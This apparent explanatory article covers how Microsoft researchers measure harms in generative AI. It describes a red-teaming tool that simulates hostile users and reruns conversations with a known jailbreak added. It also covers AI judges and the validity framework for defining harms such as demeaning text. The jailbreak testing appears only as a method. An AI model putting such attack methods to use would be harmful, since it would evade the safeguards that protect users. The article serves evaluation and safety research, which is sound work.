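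A customer connects a chatbot to the tool and chooses how many conversations to run and the maximum number of turns. One model simulates a hostile user and another scores the chatbot's replies. To test for jailbreaks, the tool runs a set of conversations twice, the second time with a known jailbreak added to the first message. It reports how often the jailbreak led to a more harmful reply.

The tool is now part of Microsoft Foundry and uses versions of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, for both jobs. In Microsoft's current documentation, harmful content gets a severity score from 0 to 7, and anything above 3 fails by default. For hate and unfairness, a factual account of a group's history would normally score no more than 3, slurs would score 4 or 5, and encouraging hate crimes would score 6 or 7. Newer tests check whether AI agents, which take actions using other software, do something their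 developer has prohibited or leak sensitive data.

Microsoft has compared the automated scores with human scores on 500 short English texts for each type of content. The two matched closely for sexual content and self-harm but less well for violence and for hate and unfairness. Microsoft did not publish the agreement rates. The human raters and the model used somewhat different guidelines, especially for hate and unfairness, so some of the disagreement may come from the guidelines rather than from errors by the model. Each text had only one turn, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the tool would score long conversations like those that caused trouble in 2023.

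Microsoft acknowledges that the customer tool's test for hateful and unfair content does not currently cover disability, religion or sexuality, although its definition of such content mentions ability. A chatbot could therefore pass the test without being asked about disabled people. Wallach's examples from the Bing work included sexuality, so the internal tests probably covered more than the customer tool does. In 2023 her team worked with the staff of Microsoft's chief accessibility officer on how AI systems represent people with disabilities. They studied what fair representation would mean and how a system's responses can reflect ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, and they talked with community leaders about their experiences. Ray reported that the team wanted to turn this into a definition clear enough to measure, but gave no measurements. Microsoft may measure disability-related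 harms internally, but these documents do not show that it does.

### Automating more of the work

Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, which helps explain why it wants to automate more of its testing. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) credits STAC with the framework behind the company's automated evaluations. It also reports that STAC found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of one AI system to judge another. Wallach's team had used GPT-4 in this way for Bing, but only after checking its labels against experts' labels. Without published agreement rates for harmful content, outsiders can't judge whether those checks were good enough.

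In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced ASSERT, a free, open-source tool that builds on this research. A developer describes in ordinary language how a system should behave. The software then produces a taxonomy of behaviors, writes test scenarios, runs them and scores the results with supporting evidence, according to the project's page, *ASSERT*. The Bing team followed much the same sequence, except that experts wrote the taxonomy themselves. Magooda and colleagues had warned that an automated system will not flag a badly written definition. Developers would therefore be wise to review the taxonomy, which ASSERT lets them do before they run the tests.

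## The framework for measuring generative AI systems

A developer who reviews a taxonomy of harms needs a way to tell a good definition from a bad one. Wallach was working on that problem well before Bing Chat. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argued that poor proxies, like those in Wallach's teaching and policing examples, cause many of the harms researchers have found in automated systems. Wallach wrote the paper with Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan, and it appeared at a fairness conference in 2021.

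One of their examples is software that picks patients for extra medical care. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but had the software predict who would cost the most. Black patients had less access to care, so they tended to cost less than white patients who were equally ill. An earlier study of one such system found that only 18% of the patients the system selected were Black. More accurate predictions would not have helped, because the software was predicting cost rather than need.

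Jacobs and Wallach borrowed two tests from the social sciences, reliability and validity. Reliability is whether a measurement comes out the same when nothing has changed. One model of teaching quality gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the model was unreliable. Validity is whether a measurement reflects the intended concept and suits its intended use, and even a reliable measurement can be invalid.

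Other disputes are about the definition itself. An investigation found that COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending in the US justice system, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. A program like COMPAS can't meet both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach concluded that the two sides had different ideas of fairness, and that arguing in mathematical terms kept the people affected from seeing the choice between values.

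### Separating the definition from the test

Wallach and her colleagues extended this approach to generative AI in 2024, drawing on a 2001 article by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier about measuring abstract and disputed concepts. Two researchers who disagree about whether a country is a democracy may have different definitions (one requires a free press, the other only elections), or they may share a definition and read the evidence differently. Adcock and Collier's method separates the choice of definition from the reading of the evidence, so the researchers can tell which one they disagree about.

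Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) applied the method to AI and added to it in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement*, a workshop paper with Wallach as last author. They describe each task as measuring the amount of a concept in a population of instances. An evaluator therefore has to specify which instances matter and how to summarize them, as well as what the concept means.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper by 20 authors for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, gave the fullest version. It has four levels:

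- The background concept is everything people might mean by a term such as "demeaning."
- The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things that people can observe.
- Measurement instruments are the procedures and artifacts that evaluators use, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules.
- Measurements are the results.

Systematization narrows the background concept to a definition. Operationalization turns the definition into instruments, and application uses the instruments to produce measurements. Interrogation checks whether the definition, instruments and measurements are valid, and the evaluators may revise any of them as a result.

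The paper's main example is text that demeans social groups in the output of a system such as a chatbot. Evaluators might start by choosing women, people over 40 and people with disabilities as the groups. They might then adopt a general definition, such as text with dehumanizing or offensive associations. That definition leaves a lot to individual judgment, so they look through research in linguistics, psychology and other fields for specific language patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. For each pattern, they use the number of times it occurs in a reply as an indicator. Their rule for combining the indicators is to add them up.

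To operationalize the definition, the evaluators choose annotators, write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run pilot studies. Sociolinguists are good at identifying the patterns, members of the groups have relevant experience, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. With invented numbers, the annotations for four replies might look like this:

| Reply | Compares a group to animals | Compares a group to objects | Compares a group to a disease | Total |
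|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The total is 5, and three of the four replies contain demeaning text. If a fix removed two of the three instances in reply C, the total would fall to 3 but the share of affected replies would stay at 75%. The evaluators should decide which figure they need before they start.

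The result also depends on whether the replies come from ordinary conversations or from deliberate attacks, as in red teaming. A product that hasn't launched has no ordinary conversations to sample, so evaluators can simulate users, as the Bing team did. Wallach and colleagues warned that such simulations need careful validation.

### Seven kinds of validity

Nobody can look up the true amount of demeaning text in a reply, so evaluators have to support their measurements with several kinds of evidence. Wallach and colleagues took seven from the 2021 conference paper and applied each to their example:

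- Face validity is whether the definition and results look reasonable. A colleague might notice that the patterns leave out common slurs.
- Content validity is whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept and the instruments follow the definition. A software bug that left one pattern out of the total would be a failure of content validity.
- Convergent validity is whether the results resemble those of other validated instruments, such as a classifier trained to find the same patterns.
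- Discriminant validity is whether the results differ enough from measurements of other things. A reply can be hostile without demeaning any group.
- Hypothesis validity is whether the results support what people already know, for instance that demeaning text is a common source of complaints.
- Predictive validity is whether the results predict something related that isn't part of the definition, such as whether the user's message mentioned one of the groups.
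- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measurements. A filter based on these counts might block replies to disabled people who want help writing about their own lives.

An instrument can easily pass some of these checks for the wrong reason. One that flagged every mention of disability would do well on the predictive check, because replies that mention disability usually follow messages that mention it too. Evaluators would discover the problem only by looking at replies that mention disability harmlessly.

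The paper's most instructive example is a missing pattern, calling people with disabilities "inspirational." The example seems to come from the researchers' own work in industry. Suppose reply B praised wheelchair users as inspirational for going to work. The remark sounds kind but is condescending, because it treats an ordinary activity as remarkable. The definition has no pattern for it, so the annotators correctly record a zero, and would do so however careful they were. A disabled person who read the list of patterns could spot the gap without knowing any machine learning. Adding the pattern would raise the total from 5 to 6.

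The evaluators would still have to decide what kind of harm the remark is. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) tried to make such decisions more rigorous. Emily Corvi and Hannah Washington belong to STAC, and Wallach was the last author. Speech act theory distinguishes an utterance's words from its purpose and its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question about ability, but its purpose is to request the salt, and its effect may be that someone passes it. Similarly, a chatbot's reply can stereotype a group, which can have the effect of reinforcing a social hierarchy. Corvi and colleagues defined the harm as the effect and the stereotyping as the behavior that evaluators can look for in text. Since a chatbot has no intentions, they relied on how a human reader would interpret the reply.

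Their taxonomy lists 36 patterns: four of stereotyping, 20 of demeaning and 12 of erasure, which includes denying that a group exists or ignoring its particular needs. Glorifying a group, as in "so brave in the face of so much adversity," is listed as demeaning, but elsewhere the paper gives "inspiration porn," a critical term for this kind of praise, as an example of stereotyping. A remark can do both, but an evaluator counting only demeaning text would first have to decide whether to include such praise. The paper offers definitions but doesn't test a new instrument based on them.

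### What popular benchmarks measure

Wallach and colleagues argued that machine learning researchers often skip systematization and go straight from a broad idea to a test. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms. Both relied on crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalization can be a stereotype. If they disagreed, the score mixes several definitions, and it is unclear exactly what a better score means.

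Mathematics benchmarks are based on different ideas of mathematical reasoning. MATH focuses on problem-solving, while FrontierMath focuses on AI's potential contributions to research. Some benchmarks score only the final answer, and others score the steps. An earlier study found that models' results could depend on how often particular numbers appeared in their training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. This criticism is about what a score means and isn't evidence that models can't do mathematics.

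Even for repetition of training data, which looks easier to define, evaluators have to decide how long a match must be and whether a translation counts. Repeating 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a news article counts under a 30-token minimum but not under a 50-token minimum. Evaluators must also decide whether to count all repetition or only what an attacker could efficiently extract. These choices can matter a great deal in disputes over copyright and privacy.

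Wallach and colleagues mostly reinterpreted problems that they or others had already found, and predicted that the framework would expose more. They did not rerun any of these benchmarks. Their work shows that the framework is useful for organizing criticism, but not that it leads to better tests.

### Is it worth the work?

In the paper, Wallach and colleagues answered several objections they had heard in conversation. One was that evaluators already check their instruments against data sets that people have labeled. Wallach and colleagues rightly replied that this is a single, narrow kind of evidence. In the wheelchair example, labels based on the incomplete definition would have the same gap, so an instrument could match them perfectly and still miss the remark.

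Labels can also mislead when more than one answer is reasonable. Suppose ten raters all think a comment could fairly be called either toxic or not toxic, but they must pick one, and seven pick "not toxic." The usual method records that as the correct answer and penalizes an AI judge that answers "toxic," even though all ten considered that answer reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas, Wallach and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The judge that the usual method selected performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable answers. That figure assumes their account of what makes a rating good, but it shows that the choice of validation method can change which judge a company uses.

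A judge also needs to be more than consistent. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), researchers had a language model annotate the same texts five times. Agreement between the runs was at least 0.994 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the researchers cautioned that consistency is not the same as validity.

Another objection is that evaluating AI isn't social science. Wallach and colleagues replied that people use these systems for subjective, human tasks, so many of the things worth measuring are social. This is a good answer for demeaning text, but it doesn't apply to everything evaluators measure. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems based on language models. They found that the interviewees' difficulties didn't extend to things anyone can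 observe directly, such as whether a system produces phone numbers.

For representational harms, the interviews support the framework's emphasis on clear definitions. All 12 participants had decided against public instruments they thought were invalid or too general for their products. No more than two participants used any one instrument. One had examined a data set meant to measure gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many of the samples merely contained words about gender. The same participant complained that a test produces a number but leaves open the question "when will this number become problematic?" Many participants had built their own tests from private data.

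Harvey and colleagues, with Wallach as last author, were careful not to generalize. One of their 73 cold emails led to an interview, and they found the other participants through contacts, social media and referrals. People who had struggled with public instruments were probably more likely to take part, so the study is good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it does.

The most serious objection is that the framework takes too much time and effort. Some interviewees said they didn't have time even to look for existing instruments. Wallach and colleagues replied that the framework "shouldn't be a heavy lift" for people who already think about their assumptions, and that nobody has to consult social scientists to use it, although they recommended doing so when the stakes are high. This is their weakest reply, because a year later several of the same researchers described systematization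 as "cognitively demanding and resource-intensive" and said that people often skip it.

That later paper, *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI could write a first draft of the definition. (Dhruv Agarwal of Cornell University is not the Agarwal behind Fairlearn's algorithm.) In the simple version, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model instructions and asked for a definition. In the multi-agent version, AI agents using o3 reviewed the literature, simulated a panel of experts, and then drafted and criticized definitions over several rounds. For comparison, the researchers put definitions from published papers into the same format. One expert scored the three definitions of hateful rhetoric from 1 to 5, and another scored those of digital empathy.

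| Concept and criterion | Simple version | Multi-agent version | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful rhetoric: clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hateful rhetoric: ties to observable evidence | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hateful rhetoric: detail | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Empathy: clarity | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Empathy: ties to observable evidence | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Empathy: detail | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The AI drafts mostly scored as well as or better than the published definitions, but the papers weren't written with these criteria in mind, so the scores don't show that AI writes better definitions than people. All three definitions of hateful rhetoric got the lowest possible score for clarity. In one AI draft, the definition of a target group mentioned characteristics that were missing from its list of groups. An AI draft may save writing time, but someone still has to check it, which takes a lot of time. The two experts, both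 co-authors of the paper, each spent about 15 hours on the review.

The researchers also labeled the same texts using different definitions of each concept and tested how well one set of labels predicted another. The scores, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no help, ranged from 0.345 to 0.505 for hateful rhetoric and from 0.124 to 0.317 for empathy. Two evaluators could both claim to measure empathy and get largely unrelated results, which is a strong argument for writing the definition down. But Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues did not test whether their definitions led to better annotations or made practitioners' work easier. A direct test would assign some teams the framework and others their usual methods, then compare their evaluations.

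### Who decides, and what changes

Other researchers have adopted parts of the framework. For example, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the validity checks from Jacobs and Wallach to examine AI judges. Wallach also worked with researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several universities on a broader case for reform, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). They argued that fixed benchmarks have validity problems and that evaluating systems case by case rarely works at scale.

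Critics often say this literature offers too little practical guidance. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) points out that researchers working on unfairness have little guidance on what systematization should include, how detailed it should be or who should take part. It proposes a process for identifying the benefit or harm at stake, the factors that should decide who receives it, and the factors that should not. In lending, these might be the loan, the applicant's ability to repay and the applicant's sex.

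Wallach and her colleagues have begun to work on who should take part in measurement. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (2026), Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues studied how to involve stakeholders in checking and revising definitions, using erasure as an example. Wortman Vaughan, a co-author of that paper, also contributed to *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), for which researchers worked with three communities on criteria for judging images. They found that applying such criteria automatically remains an open problem and that close participation is hard to combine with large-scale testing. Teams with few human raters and little data from real use face a similar tradeoff, and *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) describes how they balance validity against their other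 needs as an open question.

A more basic challenge is that most evaluations measure a system's output rather than its effects on the people who use it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) calls for measuring whether people become better able to achieve their goals over time. The framework's concepts can include such effects, but its main worked example counts patterns in text. Corvi and colleagues acknowledged that some effects, such as people withdrawing from public debate, can't be measured from a system's output alone and would probably require studies of human behavior over time.

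Wallach and colleagues acknowledged that better measurements won't necessarily improve how people develop, use or regulate AI. The interviews by Harvey and colleagues suggest one reason, which is that practitioners often put off measuring harms they couldn't see a clear way to fix.
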